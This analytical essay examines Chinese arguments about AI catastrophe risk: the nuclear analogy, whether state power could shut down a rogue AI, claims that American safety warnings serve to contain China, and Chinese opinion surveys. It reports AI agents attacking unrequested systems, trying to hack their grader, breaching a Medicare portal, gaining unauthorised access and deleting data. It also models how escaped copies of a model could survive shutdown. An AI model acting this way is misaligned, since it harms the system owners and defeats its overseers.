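People who warn of catastrophe often compare AI with nuclear weapons. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI, wants governments to control it in a similar way, and in July 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), who both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reject the comparison in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the trap of the nuclear analogy").

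They argue first that AI spreads much more easily than nuclear technology, which came from secret laboratories and has a limited set of uses. AI advances largely through open code and becomes valuable only when many people apply it, and in that respect they find it closer to solar power.

Nuclear and AI risks also differ in kind. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but not where all of it lies, a problem Su and Jia call "information asymmetry". With AI, no one, including the regulator, can say in advance what will go wrong or where, which Su and Jia call "shared ignorance" (共同无知).

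Su and Jia also object to the comparison with the Cold War. The Soviet and American blocs hardly traded with each other, while the Chinese and American economies are closely connected, and many other countries and organisations now matter. Su and Jia think the comparison encourages Americans to treat AI as a contest they must win. They see this thinking in the American export rules of January 2025, which would have kept advanced chips and model weights from China. They say DeepSeek's open models show how ineffective such a blockade is.

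Su and Jia conclude that governments should not make policy out of fear. They expect nuclear-style controls to widen the gap between rich and poor countries and slow innovation. Such controls might even cause a race, they argue, because countries that remember how the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted latecomers would hurry to develop AI before similar rules could stop them. They want public discussion to separate short-term risks from long-term ones and not to focus on superintelligence or doomsday.

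Su and Jia argue convincingly against copying nuclear institutions, but their case against preparing for catastrophe is weak. If nobody knows what form the danger will take, nobody can assume it will be small. They reply that uncertainty is normal in international security and that people must learn to live with it, but governments normally do so by preparing for several outcomes, including the worst.

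Some of their own advice also resembles what they criticise. They object when politicians choose historical comparisons to suit an agenda, but recommend comparisons that will not alarm the public. They also propose controlling the components that allow AI to spread instead of the finished product. Nuclear inspectors do much the same by tracking uranium and plutonium, and advanced chips would be an obvious AI equivalent.

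If Su and Jia are right about how AI spreads, the institutional argument is much weaker, because a central authority will struggle to shut down a technology that is distributed as open code and fails in ways no one predicted.

### The argument from state control

Kuo imagines that if an AI went rogue, Beijing would simply "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout" and detain the people responsible. In Russia, Life.ru covered her report and summarised the view of unnamed Chinese experts that the authorities could restrict the internet, shut down infrastructure and stop a dangerous technology by administrative order. Some parents share this confidence and told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit harmful ones.

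China's government does have these powers. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, it cut the region off from most of the internet for about ten months, which few other governments could have sustained.

But stopping a dangerous AI takes more than the power to shut it down. Officials have to notice the problem, find the computers involved, have authority over them and accept the losses from turning them off. The Chinese state has unusually strong authority over computers inside China. It may be weaker at noticing problems, partly because of censorship. For example, censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and such posts are one way officials can learn that a system is failing.

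Arrests have a similar weakness. In 2019 a Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui for creating the first gene-edited babies, but by then the babies were a year old. The threat of prison probably makes some operators more careful, but it also gives an engineer whose model has gone wrong a reason to keep quiet. The government doesn't rely on its powers alone, and its AI safety framework warns that AI might "break loose".

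### Copies, dependence and borders

Open-weight models are the hardest case for the institutional argument, and Chinese companies are their strongest supporters. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify the models for defensive work, which is one good reason for that support. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports experts' warning that other people can also modify and distribute them without permission.

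Suppose 100 computers around the world are running copies of a dangerous model, and each has a 99 percent chance of being found and shut down. If those chances are independent, the probability of stopping every copy is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, so at least one copy would probably survive. The chance of shutting down a computer abroad would actually be much lower than 99 percent, because Chinese police have no authority there.

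Economic dependence on AI makes shutting it down harmful even inside China. In the 2023 Global Times article, Chen and Yi quoted Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, who predicted that people might one day discover that they do not control the machines running society and the economy, and cannot turn them off. China's plan for AI to reach more than 90 percent penetration by 2030 would bring that situation closer. The 2009 Xinjiang blackout hit one region, but a national one in 2030 could stop payments, deliveries and hospital systems. An official who suspected a model of misbehaving would therefore be tempted to delay a shutdown, since it would certainly cause damage now and the model might only cause damage later.

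Dependence on AI can also grow faster than supervision of it. *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026) describes hundreds of people queuing outside the Shenzhen headquarters of the technology company Tencent in March to install an AI agent called OpenClaw. Most were pensioners or students. China soon had more OpenClaw users than any other country, and some found that the agent had deleted sensitive data.

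An agent can also do harm in a country where it isn't running. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. As Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The agent was not unstoppable, and a country with China's control over its networks might have blocked the agent's connection if it had known about the breach. But neither Australian nor Chinese police could simply enter an American company's data centre.

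### What state power makes easier

State power is most useful against people who misuse AI. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Thorbecke argues that Beijing has a more immediate fear of people using AI to tear society apart than of rogue agents. China's police and censors have long experience with such threats. Companies must already register their models with the authorities and label AI-generated content, which helps officials trace fraudsters and propagandists. These measures are less useful against an AI system that does something nobody asked it to do.

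The state could also make all Chinese laboratories pause together. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but Beijing could remove that problem within China with a single order. The same power would help China keep its side of a joint slowdown with the United States. China isn't the only country whose government has such power. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that alarm over Mythos led the White House to create what amounts to a licensing system for frontier models.

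Licensing works best before a company publishes a model's weights. In July 2026, Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access, according to a Reuters report cited by ChinaTalk, but those limits would not affect models that people abroad had already downloaded.

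## The claim that safety warnings are a tactic to slow China

The Chinese government could order its laboratories to slow down, but it would have little reason to if it thought the danger was exaggerated. The most prominent calls for a slowdown in 2026 came from American companies that compete with Chinese ones, and many Chinese commentators doubted their motives.

The commentators make two accusations, often in the same sentence. The commercial accusation is that American AI companies warn of danger to protect their market, because strict safety rules would burden cheaper rivals, including other American companies. The political accusation is that the United States uses the warnings to contain China, meaning to keep it from gaining power, by limiting its access to chips, models and markets. Evidence for one accusation doesn't necessarily support the other, because a company may want safety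 rules that its own government rejects, and officials with no commercial interest may want to hold China back.

### Anthropic's paper of May 2026

Most of the dispute concerned Anthropic. On 14 May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models in 2028. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Chinese companies win foreign customers with cheaper systems. Anthropic wanted the first, and asked the American government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, punish distillation, restrict Chinese access to American models, and promote American AI abroad.

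Anthropic's main reason was political. Repressive governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and Anthropic feared that AI would remove that limit. It wrote that responsibility for the technology "should rest with democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes". It also expected China's armed forces to use new capabilities within weeks.

Anthropic's other reason was that companies in a close race may release models without proper safety precautions, and governments may hesitate to regulate them. It said that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. American government testers had also found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic supported safety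 talks with Chinese experts, but thought they would go best if the United States had a large lead.

Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) replied in June that an AI company had no business advising Washington on how to contain China. It argued that the paper had three commercial aims: to make Chinese companies look like imitators, to weaken them through government restrictions, and to sell more American AI abroad. It reported that Anthropic charged two to three times as much as OpenAI for comparable work and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek. It suggested that Anthropic cut its prices instead of hiring geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year.

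The May paper is direct evidence that Anthropic supports containment, since Anthropic openly asked for it there. It is much weaker evidence that warnings about loss of control are a tactic, because Anthropic mainly warned about what the Chinese government might do with AI that works as intended. Someone could reject every proposal in the paper and still fear that AI will escape human control.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, comparing the company's confidence to religious dogma. He noted that Amodei's forecast for transformative AI had moved from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, and that electricity had taken decades to change how armies fought. He also thought Anthropic was poorly placed to judge others for copying, because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated books.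 The history of electricity is a good reason to doubt that a small lead in models would quickly decide a war. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can launch them without rebuilding an army around the new technology.

Anthropic questioned its opponents' motives too. The May paper suggested that Chinese officials and state media called export controls futile to influence American policymakers. But it also cited complaints from Chinese AI executives that a chip shortage was holding them back, which is better evidence that the controls were working.

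### Fudan University on the June pause proposal

On 4 June, Anthropic warned in another report, *When AI Builds Itself*, that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. The company wanted leading laboratories in several countries to be able to slow down or pause together, with a way to check that everyone had done so. Yao Xu and four colleagues examined Anthropic's motives in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

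They first pointed to the timing of Anthropic's warning. On 1 June, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion, the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Three days after the filing, it published figures showing that its Claude model wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software. The figures supported the warning, but they were also evidence to investors of how good the product was. Five days later, Anthropic released two new models. It had called for a collective pause but had not clearly promised to slow its own work.

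Yao and his colleagues also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic refuses to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Fudan scholars noted that these limits mainly protect Americans. A Chinese official has good reason to doubt that a company helping to plan cyberattacks on other countries has China's safety in mind.

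The American government's conduct fits the political accusation less well. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop its two limits. According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, Chinese outlets enjoyed seeing a loud promoter of the "China AI threat" restricted on national security grounds. Then, on 12 June, the government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The company could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A government using Anthropic's warnings as part of a plan is unlikely to have damaged the company's business this way, though it might still have wanted to contain China by other means.

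Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) made the commercial accusation more carefully, arguing that a company's safety claims and its business interests can reinforce each other. For example, Amodei had proposed that outside experts be required to test every model above a certain size. Anthropic already pays for extensive testing, so such a law would cost it little, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers would face a large new expense. Anthropic probably would gain from the law, just as a drug company with good laboratories gains from laws on drug testing. That advantage is a reason to design the rule carefully and perhaps to help smaller developers pay, but it has little bearing on whether the models need testing.

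### Amodei's slowdown proposal

Amodei made his best-known call for a slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could hijack computers across the internet.

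He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way to verify it.

Training would continue under the plan, but companies would take longer to make each model safe.

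Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when he did not sign the pause letter. He wrote that researchers could learn little about the dangers from the models of the time because they were too weak, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The Fudan scholars had found it suspicious that he called for a pause only once his company was worth nearly a trillion dollars. But commercial interest doesn't explain very well why he didn't sign in 2023. Anthropic was behind OpenAI then, so a pause would have given it time to catch up, as it would have for Chinese companies.

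The same essay contains the strongest evidence for the political accusation. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and stronger action against distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted his prediction that these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Yet he also said a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this contradictory.

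The two requests are consistent. Suppose the United States is 6 months ahead and its laboratories need an extra 12 months for safety work. If they take that time while China continues at full speed, they end up 6 months behind. If export controls first widen the lead to 18 months, they can take the 12 months and still be 6 months ahead. A person who sincerely fears both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead in AI would therefore want to restrict China and slow down at home. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) similarly argues that the United States would lose little by slowing down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

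The plan is much less attractive to China, which would be helping to preserve its own disadvantage. The earlier calculation favored a verified joint slowdown for China because the added chance of falling behind, *q*, was only 0.05. That figure assumed China would lose ground only if the Americans cheated. If the agreement itself keeps China behind, *q* might be 0.4. With the loss from falling behind at 20, the expected loss from slowing down would then be 0.4 × 20 = 8, compared with 5 from going fast. China should refuse such an agreement even if the inspections work perfectly and Amodei is sincere.

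### The Foreign Ministry's two answers

On 14 September, a Reuters reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about both the call for a slowdown, which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had supported, and Amodei's statement that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. In the ministry's Chinese text, Guo objected to people who spread "all kinds of threat narratives" (各种威胁叙事) and engage in confrontation and vicious competition, saying this would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The English report by the official news agency Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), used "fear-mongering" in place of "threat narratives".

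The two wordings suggest different complaints. "Threat narratives" could easily mean stories about a Chinese threat, the subject of half the reporter's question. "Fear-mongering" sounds more like a dismissal of fears about AI itself. Chinese state media also gave different accounts of what Guo was answering. People's Daily Online presented his remarks as a reply to Altman's and Musk's calls to slow down. The state broadcaster CCTV said in a bulletin carried by Yicai that the question was about American companies calling Chinese AI a threat.

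Guo was milder the next day, when Bloomberg asked him to explain and to comment on the risk of biological weapons. According to the Chinese news site Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), he said that the faster AI advances, the sooner measures against loss of control must improve. He mentioned a safety framework that Chinese agencies had published the day before. He also said that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He did not repeat the criticism of threat narratives or endorse a slowdown.

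Together, the two answers don't amount to a claim that the danger is invented. The minister of state security also published an essay on AI threats that weekend. China also had a competing proposal. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026) records that Xi had just proposed an open-source AI initiative to the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi. Amodei wanted a group of democracies to set the pace and then approach China, while Xi was offering to share Chinese technology with many of the countries outside that group.

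### The commercial accusation in September

The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, said much more about motives than the ministry did. Its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after Reuters reported that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares, at a valuation of around $2 trillion. The company had also agreed to buy large amounts of computing power, including $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought a call to slow down would let Anthropic present weaker revenue growth as "responsible leadership". The newspaper also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work.

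In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training when a model reached a predefined level of danger. The Atlantic Council reports that Chinese commentators brought this up when they discussed the company's dispute with the Defense Department. Anthropic argued in June, fairly, that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a collective one. But after withdrawing its own promise, it can't expect rivals to take its word that it would join a collective pause.

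Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that companies benefit from making AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. He said that if the public believes AI will decide the future of civilisation, an AI company looks like "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. But he added that people should take the long-term risks seriously. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Anthropic also wanted protection from Chinese open models, which are cheaper.

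Americans have made the commercial accusation just as forcefully. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the slowdown proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which an industry obtains rules that protect it from competition. Before June, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", though he supported Amodei's call three months later. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agreed that the commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the leading company choose the rules. That objection holds even if Amodei believes what he wrote in his essay.

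The share sale can't explain Anthropic's policy on China, which predates it. Amodei (2025) called for strong export controls in a Wall Street Journal article that January. That December, Chhabra (2025), who led national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the Biden administration had not acted firmly or quickly enough to extend America's lead. The slowdown proposal was newer, so its timing is more suspicious. But binding limits on progress would threaten the growth that investors were paying for, and customers may hesitate to buy agents whose maker says that agents like them could take over the internet. The computing contracts are ambiguous too, because Anthropic needs chips to serve its existing customers as well as to train new models.

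### Export controls as a source of distrust

The political accusation doesn't depend on Anthropic, because the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips under three successive administrations. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips in foreign data centres, though the Senate had not passed it by May. An analysis cited in Anthropic's May paper forecast that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

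Export controls are only part of the reason for China's shortage. Kyle Chan, an American analyst who submitted testimony to a House committee in April 2026, said that Chinese laboratories also have less money. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies may be able to raise more money, but they need the American government's permission to buy the chips.

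Chinese leaders complain about this on the record. When American officials accused China in April 2026 of stealing AI laboratories' intellectual property, Guo Jiakun called the claims groundless and told Washington to stop "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). Xi repeated an older Chinese complaint in Shanghai about the "overstretching" of national security, as Ng and Chan noted in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026). Someone who has heard Americans cite security to justify one restriction after another will naturally look for a restriction behind the next warning, and they would find several restrictions in Amodei's essay.

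Ding argues that tighter chip controls would undermine the safety cooperation Anthropic says it wants, particularly if governments start using the chips themselves for verification. A monitoring device built into a chip could help show that a laboratory was staying within an agreed limit on training. But China would have to trust the device, which might well come from the country trying to hold China back. Controls also encourage smuggling, and people with smuggled chips have a reason to hide them from inspectors.

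Anthropic expects the opposite, that a larger American lead would give the United States more influence over AI safety in China. That could work if Beijing concluded that it couldn't catch up and accepted limits in exchange for access to chips. But neither the May paper nor the published Chinese replies to it discuss such an exchange in any detail, and pressure without a clear offer gives China more reason to build its own chips than to negotiate. Ding accepts that the controls might be worth the damage to cooperation, but he objects that Anthropic doesn't mention that damage.

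### Whether supporters and opponents of a slowdown share one aim

American leaders didn't adopt Amodei's proposal. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the United States could not halt AI development without losing its advantage over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable for what they built, but also stressed staying ahead of China. President Trump dismissed critics of AI as "very negative forces" who described things that would not happen. Guancha reported that he also said only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

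If the American government were using talk of catastrophe to contain China, we would expect its leaders to repeat that talk. Instead, President Trump thought the warnings helped China, while Chinese commentators thought they helped America. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump. Trump's reading emphasises the part of Anthropic's proposal that would slow American laboratories, which would help China compete, while the Chinese reading emphasises tighter chip controls, which would hurt it.

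In the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that both sides of the American debate over slowing AI wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought officials pursued this aim by racing and companies by pressing China to slow down. He predicted that "no company will actually slow down", because each wanted the others to slow down while it continued. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

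The claim is partly correct, since Amodei, Johnson and Bessent have all said they want the United States to stay ahead. But people with the same aim can sincerely disagree about how to achieve it. Zeng Yi and Zhou Hongyi presumably both want China to be secure, yet Zeng puts safety first and Zhou wants to hurry. The American disagreement also matters to China because a slowdown, unlike a race, might reduce the chance that an American system escapes control and harms people everywhere.

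The argument is also very hard to refute. If calling for a slowdown and refusing to slow down are both evidence of containment, an observer learns nothing from an American's choice between them. The Fudan scholars come close to the same mistake when they treat Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use as part of its brand. Anthropic said the resulting dispute would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. If both profitable and expensive decisions count as marketing, nothing the company does could show that it is sincere.

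Some evidence could separate the possibilities:

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| An American laboratory slows down at its own expense while Chinese rivals continue | The warning is at least partly sincere |
| Evaluators inside a company can publish findings that hurt it | The company accepts limits it does not control |
| Washington offers to relax chip controls in exchange for verified limits on both countries | Safety matters to it apart from containment |
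| American companies want bans on Chinese models however safe they are | Protecting the market matters more than safety |
| A slowdown applies only as long as America keeps its lead | Staying ahead takes priority over safety |

*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democratic countries to slow AI development only as far as they could while preserving their lead over China. This shows that he would accept more danger from AI to keep China behind, but it doesn't show that he invented the danger.

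Ma's prediction has not fully held up. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A year's delay while Chinese competitors kept going would be much harder to explain as a commercial tactic.

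Experts quoted in the Global Times also contradicted one another. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that Washington's preoccupation with containing China threatened to push safety and long-term risks aside. Two days later, Qi's experts described the slowdown campaign as a form of containment. Both could be right if officials neglect safety while companies only pretend to care about it. But critics of the companies would then need evidence that the companies are pretending, and officials' desire to contain China isn't evidence of that.

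### Self-interested warnings that may be true

An interested party's word deserves less trust than a neutral expert's, but evidence that others can check is just as good whoever presents it. Amodei's account of the OpenAI agents can be checked in this way. The agents belonged to a competitor, and METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the incident. Chen's own article in the Global Times listed further cases, including four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Chen also wrote there that crowning a winner in the AI race would not make the shared risks any less real.

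Similar warnings from Chinese scientists are useful evidence because the scientists gain nothing from a higher valuation for Anthropic or from American chip controls. Zeng Yi wants superintelligence research to put safety first, and Andrew Yao has spoken of existential risks from large models. MIRI has collected many such statements, but it campaigns on the subject and chose the examples, so its collection doesn't show how common these opinions are. Even a few examples, though, disprove the claim that only China's rivals are worried.

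The argument from motive also applies to the people who make it. The Global Times boasts that Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that developers have made more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Companies with so much invested in open models benefit if customers think the dangers are exaggerated. Neither this interest nor Anthropic's share sale makes either side wrong.

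Amodei's claim about China deserves more suspicion than his claim about AI. His fear that agents will escape control rests partly on incidents that outsiders can investigate. His belief that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger depends much more on political judgement, and his company would profit if Washington acted on it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls that belief "more asserted than demonstrated", although he agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh armies, factories and alliances. Chinese advocates of racing ahead face the same question about China.

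## How common the view is

Only a few dozen people in China, including Zhou Hongyi and Zeng Yi, have argued in public about racing ahead. Since 2021, researchers have surveyed Chinese scientists, engineers and students about the dangers of AI. They asked whether anyone should build AI as capable as humans, whether laboratories should pause, and whether AI threatens humanity, but not whether falling behind would be a greater danger. Someone who supports building such AI doesn't necessarily hold the view, because people can want a technology without thinking that its absence is the greatest danger they face.

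### Wanting strong AI and fearing it

Zeng Yi, who now argues for putting safety first, ran an early survey with his colleague Sun Kang. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* reports the answers to their 13 questions about strong AI, their term for AI that equals or surpasses humans in all aspects of intelligence. They ran the anonymous questionnaire online from 18 May to 14 July 2021 and spread it through the messaging app WeChat. Respondents could skip questions. Of the 1,049 questionnaires returned, 1,032 were valid. About 29 percent of the respondents were AI scholars or developers, 27 percent worked in other natural sciences, 5 percent were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and the rest had other occupations.

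Of the respondents, 77.13 percent said strong AI should be developed, and 68.41 percent said it posed existential risks, meaning threats to human survival. Four organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Computer Federation, also invited 63 experts who held fellowships or similar honours. Among these experts, 79.03 percent said strong AI should be developed and 72.13 percent saw an existential risk.

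Many respondents must therefore both want strong AI and see it as an existential risk. The two figures for all respondents add up to 145.54 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 45.5 percent said yes to both. That minimum is about two-thirds of those who saw an existential risk. The experts' percentages match 49 out of 62 answers and 44 out of 61, so at least 30 of the 63 experts said yes to both. A Chinese scientist who calls for strong AI may also be quite frightened of it.

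The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because the question about risk didn't cover how large the risk was. A respondent could say yes whether they put the chance of disaster at 1 percent or 60 percent. About 69 percent of respondents also thought strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans, so many evidently saw the danger as avoidable. When Zeng and Sun asked people to describe the risks in their own words, the most common worry was that strong AI would be uncontrollable.

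Zeng and Sun's list of the experts' reasons for wanting strong AI includes higher productivity, help with natural disasters and exploring the universe, but not competition with other countries. However, the survey took place before ChatGPT, when the experts had not yet seen Chinese companies rush to catch up with an American model and had less reason to think about international competition.

### Chinese opinion on the pause letter

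Zeng's group ran a quicker survey when the pause letter appeared. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) covers 566 people who had filled in an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April 2023, less than a week after the letter. The centre reports that they came from most of China's provinces but doesn't explain how it found them. They were unusually well informed, since 92 percent already knew about large AI models.

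| Answer to the call for a pause | Share |
|---|---|
| Support a pause of at least six months for systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39 percent |
| Support a six-month pause for all large models | 5.65 percent |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57 percent |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51 percent |

These answers add up to 93.12 percent, and the centre doesn't account for the other 39 or so people. Roughly a third wanted some kind of pause, slightly more than the share who opposed one. The people who doubted a pause would work are hard to count on either side, since they might have preferred a stronger measure or none.

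Respondents disagreed far less about rules. The centre asked whether a framework for ethics, safety and governance should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, and 90.81 percent said yes, as did 82.66 percent of those who opposed the pause. Zhou Hongyi's combination of fast development and security standards was therefore common among these respondents, although a framework is easy to support before anyone has specified what it forbids.

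The centre also summarised the comments of people who opposed the pause or doubted it would work. Some thought the benefits of large models outweighed the drawbacks, or that governments could regulate AI without stopping it. Others thought nobody would really stop, and one called the letter "just a show". A few thought the models were too weak to justify the concern, which is close to the claim that catastrophe is too distant to plan for. The summary doesn't mention fear that China would fall behind or suspicion that the letter was aimed at China. It mentions rivalry between countries only as a worry of a tiny number of people who supported a pause, who thought the rivalry made large models more dangerous.

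The centre describes one of its figures in two incompatible ways. In one passage, 45.71 percent of the people who opposed the pause worked on large models. In another, 45.71 percent of the people who worked on large models opposed the pause. The centre's other numbers fit the second version better. There were 173 opponents, or 30.57 percent of the 566 respondents, and no whole number of people out of 173 comes to 45.71 percent. But 32 out of 70 does, and 57 out of 70 comes to 81.43 percent, the share of large-model practitioners who wanted mandatory rules. The survey therefore probably reached 70 such practitioners, of whom 32 opposed the pause. That is less than half, but a higher rate than among respondents in general, as one would expect from people whose work was at stake.

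### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. These are China's two leading universities, and many of their graduates will later run Chinese companies and ministries. Corvino and Li recruited participants through each university's "Treehole", an online forum open only to its current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each.

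Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and only 7.49 percent disagreed. More students opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems (43.29 percent) than supported one (35.16 percent). By contrast, 58 to 61 percent of American adults supported a pause in a 2023 YouGov poll.

Corvino and Li also asked the students to rank the most likely causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the low ranking is not distinctively Chinese. A ranking also doesn't measure how worried people are. In a separate question about the dangers of AI, existential risk received the second-most first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

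The students' answers on whether AI could eventually threaten the human race are better evidence of low concern. Only 17.32 percent agreed that it could, while 63.71 percent disagreed. In YouGov's poll, 44 percent of Americans thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction.

Most of the students nonetheless wanted controls and cooperation. 85.3 percent agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 60.7 percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. (The summary of Corvino and Li's article misprints these figures as 31 and 7 percent.) Students who thought American talk of safety was only a trick would have had little reason to want that cooperation. But the survey had no question about American motives, and Corvino and Li point out that both results match what the Chinese government prefers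 to hear.

### How the wording changes the answer

The headline figures for Chinese fear of AI fell from 68 percent in 2021 to 17 percent in 2024, but other figures from 2024 make it unlikely that fear fell that sharply. In March 2024, a month before the student survey, a poll by the state-backed news outlet The Paper found that 63 percent of respondents thought the continued development of AI might lead to loss of control. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a review by a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, reports this poll and notes that more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35 and that it is unclear what they understood by "loss of control".

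| Survey | What people answered | Share who saw or named the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun, May to July 2021 | Whether strong AI poses existential risks | 68.41 percent |
| The Paper, March 2024 | Whether AI's continued development might lead to loss of control | 63 percent |
| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | Whether AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.32 percent |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June to July 2024, worldwide | What one thing worries them most about AI | 3.4 percent named existential risk |

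The worldwide figure of 3.4 percent comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. People could name only one main worry, so the figure excludes anyone who put misinformation first and extinction second. A further 4 percent named alignment and control.

The surveys also differ in the kind of AI they asked about. Zeng and Sun asked people to imagine a machine at least as intelligent as a human and say whether it would be dangerous. Corvino and Li asked about AI in general, and only half of their students expected it ever to become more intelligent than people. A student who thought strong AI would be deadly but would never exist could truthfully answer yes to Zeng and Sun and no to Corvino and Li. The claim that catastrophe is too distant depends on the distinction between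 whether strong AI would be dangerous and when, if ever, it will exist, so a survey has to ask about each separately.

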